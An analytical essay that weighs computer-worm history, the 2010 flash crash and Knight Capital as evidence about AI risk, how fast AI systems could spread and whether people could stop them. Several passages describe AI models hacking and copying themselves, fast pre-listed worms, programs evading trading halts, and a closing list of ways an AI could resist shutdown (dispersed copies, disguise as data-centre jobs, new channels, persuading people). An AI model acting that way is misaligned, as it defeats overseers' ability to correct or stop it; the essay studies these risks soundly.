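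Kurzweil's 2005 book repeated the argument and added 911 call centres to the list of places where a software failure could kill. Kurzweil (2006) estimated that electronic communication had brought benefits "hundreds of times greater" than the damage. This is weaker than his original claim that the damage was below one-tenth of 1 percent of the benefit, which would make the benefit more than a thousand times greater. He gave no calculation for either figure.

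### Damage, benefit and the worst case

The ratio is a good answer to the question of whether to give up computers. Kurzweil told Congress that nobody would suggest giving them up because of viruses, and he was surely right. This was a fair point against Joy, who wanted people to give up some technologies altogether.

The ratio of past damage to benefit is much weaker evidence about the worst that could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology brings in $1,000 a year and normally does $1 of damage, but has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident costing $1 million. There is about an 82 percent chance that the first twenty years would pass without the accident, in which case damage would have been one-tenth of 1 percent of the benefit. But the expected loss is about $10,000 a year, ten times the benefit. The ratio would also fall if computers became more useful, even if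 viruses became no easier to stop.

Joy made a related complaint in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss's (2003) interview with him for Wired. He said that markets ignore catastrophes because nobody includes them in the costs, and that people were "just lucky" that no one had sent around a virus that erased disks. In fact, the CIH virus had overwritten data on many computers in April 1999. But Joy had noticed a real weakness in Kurzweil's argument. The damage from a virus depends partly on what its author decides to do with the infected machines, so limited damage is not always due to good defences. Slammer reached most of its targets but deleted nothing, because it wasn't written to delete data. NotPetya's makers chose to destroy data, and the companies it hit had to rebuild their systems.

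The failed prediction is better evidence for Kurzweil than the ratio is. Viruses became more sophisticated over many years, as people had feared, but they didn't bring the networks down. That suggests attackers were not steadily gaining an advantage over defenders, which is somewhat relevant to the worst case. How much it matters for AI depends on why the defenders kept up.

### Whether a stronger response would come in time

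Kurzweil was probably right that fewer people would release a replicator if they expected it to kill, but one release may be enough because it copies itself. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), Joy said that defenders against engineered diseases would have to stop every one, including kinds nobody had seen before, which he considered impossible. He also worried less about megalomaniacs than about an ordinary business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous result. The deterrent Kurzweil described would not stop the people running such a venture, because they would not expect it to kill anyone.

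Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about accidents. Kurzweil (2006) thought it very hard to make something deadly on a massive scale by mistake, just as nobody builds an atomic bomb by mistake. The Morris worm doesn't fit either man's view neatly, because its author apparently meant it to spread but not to overload the machines.

A strong response also has to come early enough. When Kurzweil told Congress that people would take lethal replicators vastly more seriously, his example was the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which came after the harm was done. In 2006 he wrote that defenders responded to clever new viruses within hours or days, though Slammer had infected most of its targets in ten minutes. Kurzweil (2006) also described a nightmare in which nanomachines first spread unnoticed through all living matter and then destroy it in about 90 minutes. He pointed out that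 by then it would be too late to start designing a defence.

The defence would have to exist already, and the history of computer viruses is not much help with this. As Kurzweil told Congress, the defences against viruses grew out of small responses to each new problem rather than a grand project. He thought it too early to design specific defences against nanomachines, and compared doing so to fighting software viruses before anyone had written one. Learning this way requires early attacks that do limited damage. Computer viruses supplied plenty of those, and other replicators might too if weak versions appear first, but not if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

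Kurzweil testified that defences against computer viruses had worked well partly because the software industry had almost no regulation. He complained that safety rules delayed every new medical treatment, which made him less confident about defences against engineered germs. But those rules exist largely because mistakes in medicine kill people, so a lethal threat may get more money and attention and still get a slower response, at least until the rules change, as Kurzweil wanted.

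Kurzweil also told Congress that people had controlled computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available. Yet two years later he joined Joy in opposing publication of the genome of the 1918 flu virus. Their New York Times article, *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005), called for international agreements to limit such publications and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against biological viruses. Each had accepted part of the other's remedy, and Kurzweil evidently didn't think that everything that had worked against computer viruses would work against biological ones.

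Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, also replied to Joy but gave a different reason why replicators stay within bounds. They argued that nothing can replicate without a suitable environment, and that people can change the environment. Computer users, for example, can disconnect from a network or shut their machines down. A network spreads viruses quickly, but it also spreads the cures and brings together the people working on them.

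These two defences can interfere with each other, as they did in 1988, when sites that disconnected to keep the Morris worm out also cut themselves off from advice. The point about environments still applies to adaptive programs, since they also need computers to run on, but adaptation could change how easily people can take those computers away. Brown and Duguid were not very worried about this because the robots and software agents of their day couldn't learn in any significant way, hold a real conversation or use common sense. AI systems have since become much better at all of these, so that part of their reassurance no longer holds.

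### Defences against intelligent replicators

Kurzweil reasonably described the immune system against computer viruses as evolving, but people invented both the attacks and the defences. He observed in 2006 that virus writers and defenders had equal access to the tools. Neither side faced an opponent whose copies could each work out their own way around a defence.

Joy had mentioned two cases closer to that problem in his essay. Doctors overused antibiotics and bacteria became resistant, and people sprayed mosquitoes with DDT until they became resistant too. He offered these as examples of unintended consequences, but in both cases a defence also stopped working because the target population adapted to it.

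Kurzweil came to a similar view about nanotechnology. He had already told Congress that any protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication. In 2006 he described a debate with Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, who had proposed factories that would make defensive nanomachines when needed, so the defenders would not have to copy themselves. Kurzweil expected this to work at first, but he thought that once the attacking nanomachines became intelligent enough, a "static non-replicating immune system" would fail and the defenders would have to replicate too. He accepted Joy's warning that such a system might turn on people, but argued that autoimmune disease is no reason to do without an immune system.

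Computer viruses give Kurzweil only limited evidence, even about the nanomachines he was discussing, because the defences succeeded against replicators that could not devise anything new. He could reply that the defences kept changing, as he recommended. But they changed at the speed of human programmers, which was fast enough because human programmers also devised the viruses' new methods. Defences against adaptive programs would need to change much faster, perhaps with the help of AI, and the history of viruses doesn't show whether they could. That history is somewhat reassuring about unintelligent replicators, including the simplest kinds of gray goo, but less so about germs, which evolve.

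Kurzweil claimed even less for defences against AI. He wrote that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat, and that if a hostile system is more intelligent than you, "there is really not much you can do about it". The best he could suggest was to build a civilisation with good values, such as openness and democracy, in the hope that the AI growing out of it would share them, and he admitted that this wasn't foolproof. Present-day sceptics such as Boudry still argue from computer viruses to AI, but Kurzweil made an exception for AI more intelligent than people.

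Kurzweil may have been too pessimistic about protective measures against AI, since a lock can hold a prisoner who is cleverer than the locksmith. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected for a different reason in his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity is Near*. He thought that people could design AI systems that would not want to get around protective measures, and that these systems could help find and eliminate the ones that did. He argued that Kurzweil's case for building defences against germs and nanomachines applied equally to AI. Hibbard's plan depends on people being able to make the defending systems trustworthy. Computer viruses provide little evidence about whether people can do this, because antivirus scanners had no aims of their own.

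## What does the speed of worms show about AI?

Kurzweil's reassurance depended on people having enough time to respond. Some of those who worry about AI doubt that they would, partly because of worms. Their argument has three steps:

1. Software can spread faster than people can respond.
2. AI systems are software.
3. So harm from an AI system could be complete before anyone acts.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because although some software spreads faster than people can respond, most doesn't spread at all. The argument holds only if AI systems share whatever made the fast worms fast.

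### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made a version of this argument before any computer worm existed, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He was replying to people who thought that a machine must always stay under its makers' control because nothing can come out of it that they didn't put in. He granted that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they built, but the machine might finish its task long before they did, and their understanding would come too late to help. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall and reacts, but hits it before the car can stop.

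Wiener thought that even a machine no more intelligent than a person could work faster than people could follow, in which case "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The factory is slow compared with a worm, but the danger depends on whether a machine can do the damage before people notice the problem.

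Wiener also worried about machines that learn. He described a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat its programmer. Worms with fixed behaviour provide no evidence about learning, but Slammer is a nearly perfect example of his worry about speed.

Slammer fits Wiener's proposed remedy less well. He wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, but much of that understanding already existed before Slammer. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had worked out in theory how quickly such a worm could spread in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002). Microsoft had also issued its patch six months before the worm appeared, but many people hadn't installed it.

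### From the Morris worm to an AI accident

Gizmodo's 2013 essay applies the worry about speed to AI. It focuses on narrow systems, which match or beat people at one kind of task but lack common sense. It treats the speed of the damage as a bigger worry than the power of the system. The essay discusses the Morris worm and high-frequency trading, then Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Watson's lead researcher said he didn't know why it got particular questions right or wrong. The essay concludes that a serious AI accident will become possible by the 2040s, if not sooner.

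The essay's evidence that accidents can happen too fast for people to respond comes from trading rather than from the Morris worm. This is sensible, because the worm took all night to spread and the first countermeasures were out by morning.

The essay argues less carefully for its claim that the accident would be "containable. But just barely." It states this as a fact near the start but presents it only as a hope by the end. The claim most likely rests on the essay's contrast between narrow systems and a later AI that improves itself, since a narrow system wouldn't look for ways around the people trying to stop it. If so, the reassurance doesn't extend to today's AI agents, which can work on many kinds of task and change their approach when something fails.

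Some people who warn about superintelligence now go further and treat worms as a template for AI systems that copy themselves. They argue that released code can spread before anyone detects it or repairs the flaws it uses, and that its author loses control over where it goes. They conclude that an AI system that copied itself and adapted in pursuit of a goal would be very hard to monitor or recall. The old worms support the claims about released code. Morris had no way to recall his program, and Stuxnet spread far beyond its target. But the copies these worms made didn't adapt, so they aren't evidence of what would happen if copies did.

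Slammer is the best example of a worm spreading faster than people could respond, yet writers on AI risk rarely mention it by name. Halstead and Righetti, who are concerned with economic damage, start from WannaCry and NotPetya instead. Slammer does appear in CISO Tradecraft's *Why the Next "SQL Slammer" Will Be Driven by AI*, a newsletter article for security professionals that draws on the memories of Aaron Turner, who was at Microsoft during the outbreak. According to the article, the internet "didn't just slow down; it broke". This is an exaggeration, because although many sites lost their connections, most of the companies that carry the internet's long-distance traffic seem to have stayed up.

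### How fast could Slammer have spread?

Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings. Moore and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, so an unhindered worm would have needed about 138 seconds.

The number of machines hardly affects this result. The figure of 75,000 does not cover every vulnerable machine. The researchers' monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, and the researchers were sure they had missed some. But at the same doubling time, infecting ten times as many machines would have taken only 28 seconds longer.

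The doubling time matters more and is less certain. It describes only the first minute, when one machine would have become about 130. The other nine doublings in the calculation are an extrapolation. The most accurate monitor, at the University of Wisconsin, temporarily stopped recording about 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Moore and colleagues wrote that each copy infected about seven machines a minute, and equated this with doubling every 8.5 seconds. At that rate each copy would infect a new machine about every 8.5 seconds, but new copies start infecting other machines straight away, so the total would more than double in that time. It would double about every 6 seconds, and the worm would reach 75,000 machines in about 96 seconds.

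Their figure for the probe rate allows a rough check of the doubling time. In the early phase, each copy probed about 4,000 random addresses a second, out of roughly 4.3 billion. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, a copy would find one every 14 seconds, and the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable machines, and one of 6 seconds about 125,000. Since 75,000 is a minimum, either is possible, but 8.5 seconds seems the safer figure. At any of these rates, unhindered growth would have taken less than three minutes.

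The real worm took longer (up to ten minutes), although the monitors couldn't show exactly when it infected each machine. One reason for the delay is that a worm choosing addresses at random wastes more and more of its probes on machines it has already infected. Moore and colleagues describe this with a standard model of epidemics, which can be written as:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* is the rate at which each copy infects new machines at the start. While *a* is close to zero, growth is almost purely exponential. When *a* reaches 0.9, nine out of ten probes that reach a vulnerable machine hit one that is already infected. In the model, a worm with an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds infects 90 percent of the vulnerable machines in about 165 seconds. Running out of targets would have delayed Slammer by only about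 half a minute compared with pure exponential growth.

Congestion slowed it down much more. If 75,000 copies had each kept sending 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The highest measured rate was about 55 million, less than a fifth of that. Copies on the same network competed for the same connection, and some networks failed under the load.

People did nothing to cause this slowdown. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond to threats this fast and that defences would have to be automatic. They also pointed out that Slammer was easy to notice because it never stopped sending probes. If it had stopped after ten minutes, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

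Slammer is excellent evidence that software can spread before people respond. It is weaker evidence that the harm would be complete by then. Filters still helped after Slammer had run out of machines to infect, because the harm came mainly from its traffic. If it had erased disks on arrival, operators would have had much less left to save. Speed also only helps a worm against responses that begin after its release, so machines that already had the patch were safe from Slammer.

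### Would an AI system spread as fast?

Slammer didn't need intelligence to spread faster than people could respond. This supports Wiener's point that people can lose control of a machine much simpler than themselves, and it means that a concern about speed doesn't depend on predictions about superintelligence. But Slammer's speed isn't evidence of what intelligence would add.

Slammer was fast because it was tiny and only sent out copies of itself, without examining its targets or waiting for a reply. A copy with a connection of 100 megabits a second could in principle send more than 30,000 probes a second, each containing the whole worm.

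AI models are far larger than worms. In the experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the largest model that copied itself had files totalling about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending them once over the same 100-megabit connection would take more than two and a half hours. Connections between data centres are often much faster, but the model also has to break into the new machine and start running there. In these experiments, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

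The table applies the earlier calculation to different doubling times. The last row assumes that every copy of an AI model keeps copying itself at the pace in the experiments and never fails, which favors faster spread.

| What spreads | Doubling time | Time to go from 1 copy to 75,000 if nothing slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, at the published doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
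| Slammer, at seven infections per copy per minute | About 6 seconds | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 10 hours |
| A large AI model copying itself | 30 to 60 minutes | 8 to 16 hours |

An AI model that copied itself this way would spread at about the pace of Code Red, so Slammer is a poor comparison. This is only mildly comforting, because Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines on a single day in July 2001. Ten hours gave people time to notice the worm and start warning each other, but not to protect most of the machines at risk. Air and colleagues argue that even at 30 to 60 minutes per copy, a model would spread faster than people could find and remove the copies by hand. They cite a report from the security company Mandiant in which organisations typically took ten days to detect an intrusion.

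There are also reasons to expect a slower spread than the table suggests. A large model can run only on machines with powerful graphics processors and enough memory, and few servers reachable from the internet have them. A worm that searches at random spreads half as fast if its targets are half as common. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this, because they told the model which machine to attack. Exponential growth isn't guaranteed either. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a worm that worked out its own attacks spread over a week, at a roughly constant rate at first and then more slowly.

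Slammer's speed depended on its behaviour being fixed. A program that studies each target and devises an attack needs time to do so, and today it also needs a large model. Slammer is therefore weaker evidence of how fast an adaptive worm would spread, although adaptation could make a slower worm harder to stop.

An AI system could avoid this trade-off by writing a small, fast worm instead of copying itself. The system would do its thinking before the release, and the worm could have fixed behaviour like Slammer's. Staniford and colleagues had already argued that a compact worm with a list of likely targets, starting from a few well-connected machines, could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in under thirty seconds. Slammer had no such list and found its targets by chance.

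People have used this result to argue that it is physically possible for an AI to take over the internet in moments. The argument is sound for the spreading, but somebody still has to find a suitable flaw and compile the list first. That could take weeks or months, during which other people might notice the preparations or repair the flaw. An AI system that was very good at finding flaws would shorten this stage, but Slammer's speed doesn't show by how much.

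Others in the same debate have objected that a worm can infect a machine without controlling anything important. Stuxnet ruined centrifuges but didn't let its makers run Iran's nuclear programme. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines but only made them send out more copies of itself. To use that many machines for a goal of its own, an AI system would have to find out what each one was connected to and decide what to do with it, which might take longer than infecting them.

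An AI system might also do rapid damage without spreading, if people had already given it control of something important. The trading software that caused the failures of 2010 and 2012 did its damage from the machines where its owners had installed it.

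## What do the flash crash and Knight Capital show about AI?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, retold the flash crash in a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the story a box of its own and called it a digression. The trading programs weren't particularly intelligent, he wrote, and the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from the one that concerned him in the rest of the book. He still drew three lessons from the crash:

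1. Simple programs can interact in complicated and unexpected ways, and the danger may not be obvious until something goes wrong.
2. A program keeps following a sensible instruction even after the assumption behind it has stopped being true.
3. Automation helped to end the crash as well as to cause it, because the exchange had installed an automatic halt in advance.

These are modest claims, and Bostrom's account of the day includes the recovery and the cancelled trades. At least one of his readers drew stronger conclusions from it. In *Superintelligence*, an essay about the book, Grossi (2016) told people to replace the Terminator with the flash crash as their metaphor for dangerous AI. He granted that the trading programs were not very intelligent, but suggested that many simple AI systems interacting online might be as dangerous as a single superintelligent one. He expected a disaster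 to come from a trusted program that keeps running in a situation its programmer forgot, because nobody programmed it to stop. He drew no lesson from the automatic halt on 6 May 2010, when the futures market, at least, did have a programmed stop.

### An instruction that no longer made sense

The program that sold the E-Mini contracts is the clearest example of what Bostrom meant by an assumption that fails. It was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume each minute. Bostrom writes that the program interpreted high volume as high liquidity, meaning that one could sell a lot without moving the price much. But the people who chose the rule made that assumption, and the program only multiplied the volume by 0.09.

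A simplified model shows how the rule could feed on itself. Let *S* be the number of contracts the program sells in one minute, and *B* the volume that other people would have traded anyway. Let *m* be the number of times each contract from the program changes hands within the minute, counting the first sale. The total volume is then *B* + *m* × *S*, and in the next minute the program sells:

0.09 × (B + m × S)

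Suppose *B* is 10,000 contracts a minute. If every buyer keeps what he buys, *m* is 1 and the program's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If high-frequency traders pass the contracts among themselves so that each one changes hands ten times, *m* is 10 and sales settle at 9,000 a minute, although no more people want to own the contracts than before. If *m* exceeds about 11, sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts or something else stops them.

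In the real market, *m* would have changed constantly, but the published figures indicate the scale. The program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 a minute. High-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, a rate of about 116,000 a minute. If they had kept that up for a full minute, the program would have had to sell more than 10,000 contracts in the next minute to follow its rule. The same company's earlier and more careful sale had averaged fewer than 250 a minute.

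A program with fixed behaviour could have avoided this. A rule to stop selling after the price had fallen by 2 percent, for example, would have broken the loop. But somebody has to foresee which rules a fixed program will need. An adaptive program might detect that the price was collapsing while volume rose, and infer that volume had become a bad guide. Current AI agents can often work out what an instruction was for, so in this respect adaptation makes the failure less likely.

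Bostrom adds that an algorithm, unless it is a very special kind, "does not care" that people are horrified by what it does. This covers two different problems. The selling program had no information about what its owners wanted beyond the rule itself. A superintelligent AI might fully understand what people wanted and still do something else, because its training had given it a different goal. Grossi moves quickly from the first problem to the second, following the trading program with an imagined AI that is told to make paperclips and converts the known universe into them. But the flash crash is an example of only the first problem, so it provides no evidence about whether a program that understood what people wanted would act on it, which is the question that matters most for Bostrom's main argument.

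### Programs that react to one another

The interaction between the programs is a better basis for an argument about AI. The selling program and the high-frequency traders' programs each did roughly what their owners intended, and the loop arose because each reacted to the others. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation of the crash. The argument also applies to adaptive programs, because they would react to one another too.

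Adaptation could make such interactions harder to predict. People can test fixed programs together in a simulated market, and if the simulation is realistic, the results should hold in the real market. A test of adaptive programs shows only how they behaved during that test, because they may later learn to behave differently.

Adaptive participants can also calm a market. The people who stopped trading on 6 May, checked their data and came back were adapting, and they helped prices return to normal. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech about AI and financial stability, Hall distinguishes stable systems, which absorb shocks, from unstable ones, which amplify them. Intelligent participants could make a market either more or less stable.

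How well a market catches errors may depend heavily on how much its participants differ. The sociologists Daniel Beunza and David Stark studied traders who compared their estimates with their rivals'. When the estimates disagreed, the traders looked for mistakes, which made them more accurate. But when most of them used similar models, their estimates agreed and they became confident in the same error. A market of AI agents that run on the same few models could have this problem, even if each agent is much cleverer than the software of 2010.

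AI agents could also pick up new methods from one another. The trading programs could not do this, although on 6 May 2010 one program's trades could make another trade faster or shut down. An AI agent that sees another succeed by cheating might copy the cheat and keep using it in later tasks. Interaction could then change what the agents do as well as how much they do it, which would make Bostrom's first lesson more worrying. The flash crash is not evidence of how likely this is, because nothing like it happened that day.

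Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies automated trading, told the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that he hoped people could later apply the lessons of regulating today's autonomous agents to superintelligence. The lessons about how agents interact seem the most likely to carry over, because they don't depend on how intelligent the agents are.

### Could people have stopped Knight's software?

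People who warn about superintelligence have drawn a stronger conclusion from Knight Capital than Bostrom drew from the flash crash. They argue that Knight's engineers were watching, yet the software ruined the company before they could work out how to stop it. They conclude that we can't count on human supervisors to step in, and that a superintelligent system could go from normal operation to catastrophe before anyone had time to think.

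Staff could have stopped the trading without checking individual trades, by cutting the faulty router off from the exchanges. The software made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, which was too fast for anyone to check each one, and the company lost about $10 million a minute on average. But 45 minutes is a long time to take to disconnect a router. Staff were slow because they didn't know what had gone wrong. They had ignored the warning emails and had no automatic limit to fall back on, and their first repair made things worse.

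If Knight's losses had built up evenly, disconnecting everything after two minutes would have limited them to about $20 million instead of $460 million. The case is therefore good evidence that unprepared people often fail to stop a fast program, even at a large firm with strong reasons to be careful. That counts against relying on human supervision alone. The case is much weaker evidence that prepared people would fail too, and it doesn't support the idea that a catastrophe could happen within a single thought.

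Knight's router followed the same faulty instructions throughout and didn't adapt to the staff's attempts to repair it, so whatever they learned about it stayed true. An adaptive program might change its behaviour while engineers were still diagnosing the last problem, or have a goal that gave it a reason to keep them from interfering. The conclusion that unprepared people are too slow therefore applies more strongly to adaptive AI.

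An essay published by Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, uses the same accident to argue almost the opposite about superintelligence. It says it is reassuring that machines "think like machines", and predicts that they will go on doing what their programmers tell them. It argues that the danger is their "mindlessness". Knight's software kept trading because it couldn't question its own actions or understand their consequences, and the essay argues that such failures will do more damage as software takes over more of the economy, the military and social life. It concludes that the risks of AI are already here rather than in a dystopian future.

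The essay describes the software as a new program with a hidden bug, but the problem came from an old function that Knight had left in place and accidentally switched back on. The essay's mistake hardly matters, because the old function was just as unintelligent. The incident clearly supports the claim that unintelligent software can do great damage. But that claim doesn't justify reassurance about intelligent software, just as losing money to a careless employee doesn't show that a company's careful employees are honest.

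Blaming the failure on mindless software also assumes that the software follows fixed rules. An AI agent in charge of Knight's orders might have noticed that it was still filling completed orders, and it might have read the 97 emails. But Knight's human staff could think and didn't act on the emails, so being able to understand a warning isn't enough. Someone must also be responsible for reading it and have the authority to stop the trading.

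Cartlidge, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, compared high-frequency trading with aviation, which also expects people to take over when automation fails but has a much better safety record. Automating routine work leaves people with only the hardest problems and little practice at solving them, a problem he discusses under the name "ironies of automation". Aviation has found partial solutions, and he thinks traders could borrow some of them.

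*Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) examines how the New York Stock Exchange automated its trading between 2003 and 2012 while keeping much of the social structure of its old trading floor. Its analysis of the flash crash suggests that this design was more resilient than replacing the human intermediaries with algorithms, which is some evidence that people can help in a crash. An exchange can use both automatic safety measures and human supervision, although Bostrom contrasts the two.

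### Why people keep citing the flash crash

Knight's losses nearly bankrupted it, but the flash crash is more famous. In *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash* (2016), the sociologist Christian Borch tried to explain why the crash attracts so much attention, using journalism, official reports, academic papers and about 30 interviews with people who worked in automated trading.

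A Wall Street Journal blog post used the name "flash crash" at 4:15 that afternoon, and within an hour another post on the paper's website said that everybody seemed to be using it. Borch thinks the catchy name helped, since it conveys both the speed of the fall and a suspicion about high-speed traders.

Borch found that writers disagreed about whether the crash was an extraordinary event or an example of how automated markets normally behave. The journalist Michael Lewis, for example, presented it as extraordinary in *Flash Boys*. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) counted 18,520 very fast crashes and spikes in share prices over about five years, which Borch works out as nearly 14 per trading day. They warned that people can't respond quickly enough to events that last less than a second.

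The high count depends on a very broad definition. The data company Nanex, whose founder was one of Johnson's co-authors, counted a flash crash whenever a share price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds. A $40 share that drops by 33 cents can qualify. On 6 May, by comparison, Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). Many small, sudden price changes don't show that a large crash is likely, unless the same mechanism produces both and nothing stops a small change from growing.

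A report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, cites a study by Gao and Mizrach of US shares from 1993 to 2011. The study found breakdowns in market quality every year, but not an unusual number in 2010. It also found that, outside the financial crisis, such breakdowns had become less common since a set of market reforms called Regulation NMS. If that is right, the flash crash is poor evidence that automation was steadily making markets more fragile.

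The database's listing of the crash is a little odd, because even Bostrom, who was trying to warn people about AI, had said that the programs involved weren't very intelligent. He also pointed out that no sharp line separates AI from software in general, so the listing isn't exactly wrong. But readers can easily forget from it how simple the selling program was.

Borch argues that the flash crash became famous because it combines two old fears, that technology will run out of control and that individuals in a crowd will be swept along by everyone around them. Writers describe the trading programs as a panicking herd, which makes an obscure technical event feel familiar. But Borch points out that many programs withdrew, which people in a stampede rarely do. Their owners had set them to shut down when prices moved too much.

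He also noticed that people who tell the story as a warning tend to leave out the recovery. One academic paper on the dangers of high-frequency trading mentions the trillion dollars lost but not that most of it came back. A trader Borch interviewed preferred to talk about the "Flash Recovery", which he thought trading algorithms had probably also produced. None of Borch's interviewees thought automated trading was an imminent threat in itself, but they earned their living from it, so their opinion isn't very strong evidence.

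Some of them did worry about machine learning, which is closer to the concern about AI. A man who built trading systems at a large New York bank told Borch that many people were reluctant to use machine-learning models because the models weren't intuitive. When such a model does something surprising, people find it hard to tell whether it has gone wrong or is responding to something they missed. This is rarely a problem with a rule like "sell 9 percent of volume", because anybody can check whether the program is following it.

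Programs may not have caused the flash crash by themselves. Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader working from his parents' house, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Prosecutors had accused him of contributing to the crash. Whether one man could have had much effect is still disputed, but if he did, the crash was partly the result of a person exploiting programs whose reactions he could predict.

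Why people remember a story doesn't determine whether it supports their conclusions. Borch's study is most useful as a warning about what writers leave out. Borch seems to have become more worried since then. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk*, Min and Borch call crashes between algorithms an "ever-imminent problem" for automated markets and a new kind of systemic risk. They cite the research by Johnson and colleagues that Borch had earlier treated with some suspicion.

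### Recovery and circuit breakers

Sceptics find the flash crash reassuring mainly because the market recovered. Prices came back within minutes, exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades, and regulators added new circuit breakers. Borch contrasts this with October 1987, when the US market fell by 23 percent in a day and stayed down for months. Most of the 380 financial advisers surveyed by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, said the 2010 crash had barely affected them. After a false message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account briefly sent share prices down in 2013, Vice's *Can we stop overreacting to computerized trading* similarly argued that people should respect the worst case but shouldn't make it "the foundation of how we operate".

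The 2010 crash did some lasting harm. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60 percent above or below their pre-crash levels, so somebody who sold a $40 share for $20 bore the loss. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, said that investors pulled back from the stock market for months. Another study found that trading became more expensive for at least two weeks, though it couldn't fully separate the effects of the crash from those of the European debt crisis.

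Automatic safeguards also caused some of the harm. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share once its price drops below a chosen level. According to Schapiro, the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders in half an hour. If they had sold at 10 percent below the day's closing prices, which she considered conservative, the investors would have lost over $200 million. A stop-loss order protects one investor from a slow decline, but thousands of them selling at once make a sudden fall worse. The programs that shut down when prices moved too far had a similar effect, because each protected its owner by no longer trading, which left the market with one fewer potential buyer.

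Bostrom's third lesson therefore needs a qualification. A halt that was ready in advance ended the fall in futures, as he says. But the exchange's pause worked because it stopped everyone at once, and safeguards that acted separately for each trader deepened the fall in shares. It was largely people who restored order in the stock market. Anyone who uses the crash as a model for controlling AI has to ask what the safeguard protects, as well as whether it is automatic.

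Sceptics can reply that regulators learned from the flash crash. IT Brew reports that its speed led the SEC and other agencies to introduce new circuit breakers and other ways to halt a runaway market. These rules didn't prevent the disorder of 24 August 2015. That morning, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares, diverged from the value of the shares they held. The new circuit breakers paused trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds, or the reverse. Some of the pauses made matters worse because traders couldn't do this while either had stopped trading.

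In arguments about narrow AI, people who are fairly relaxed about the subject have argued that if a single AI system ran the electricity grid or the internet, the danger would be obvious enough for ordinary precautions to deal with it. Others have replied that the flash crash shows how fragile such systems can be, and that the rules adopted afterwards failed to protect investors in 2015. The reply is fair but incomplete. Regulators had prepared for a repeat of 2010 and got something different, but the market recovered in 2015 too, and regulators then turned their attention to the funds. Both sides can cite the 2015 episode, because the safeguards failed to prevent a disturbance and the market survived it anyway.

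The cycle of failure, recovery and repair depended on features of markets that have little to do with how clever the trading programs were, and AI systems used elsewhere might not allow it. An exchange measures prices continuously, so it can quickly detect that something is wrong. Pausing trading for five seconds does little harm, and the exchange can cancel trades afterwards, whereas nobody can undo a power cut or restore deleted files that have no backup. A runaway AI system in another setting might not affect any single number that people could monitor for signs of trouble, and stopping it might be harmful if a hospital or a power company relied on it.

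A trading pause may work less well against a program that can adapt. The pause at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not depend on the selling program's behavior, and the program went on selling afterwards. But the program also did nothing to avoid the pause. An adaptive program instructed to finish the sale quickly might have sold related investments in another market while the E-Mini was closed. If it had learned when pauses happen, it might have sold faster before the next one. Human traders may already do this, and economists call it the magnet effect.

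An exchange can limit such evasion by coordinating its halts with other exchanges, since even a highly capable program needs somewhere to trade. The Chicago exchange could stop all E-Mini trading instantly because every trade went through its computers. Nobody has that kind of control over an AI model that people can download and run on their own computers.

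## Does the history of stopping worms tell us whether an AI could be stopped?

Some people who warn about AI cite worms to argue that we couldn't simply turn off a dangerous system, because it would have no central point where people could halt it. An AI model is a set of files that people can copy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, turn up on file-sharing networks and private servers soon after release. A system with copies in many places would survive the loss of any one of them. It might also disguise itself as an ordinary job in a data centre, find a new way to communicate when people blocked the old one, or persuade somebody to restart it.

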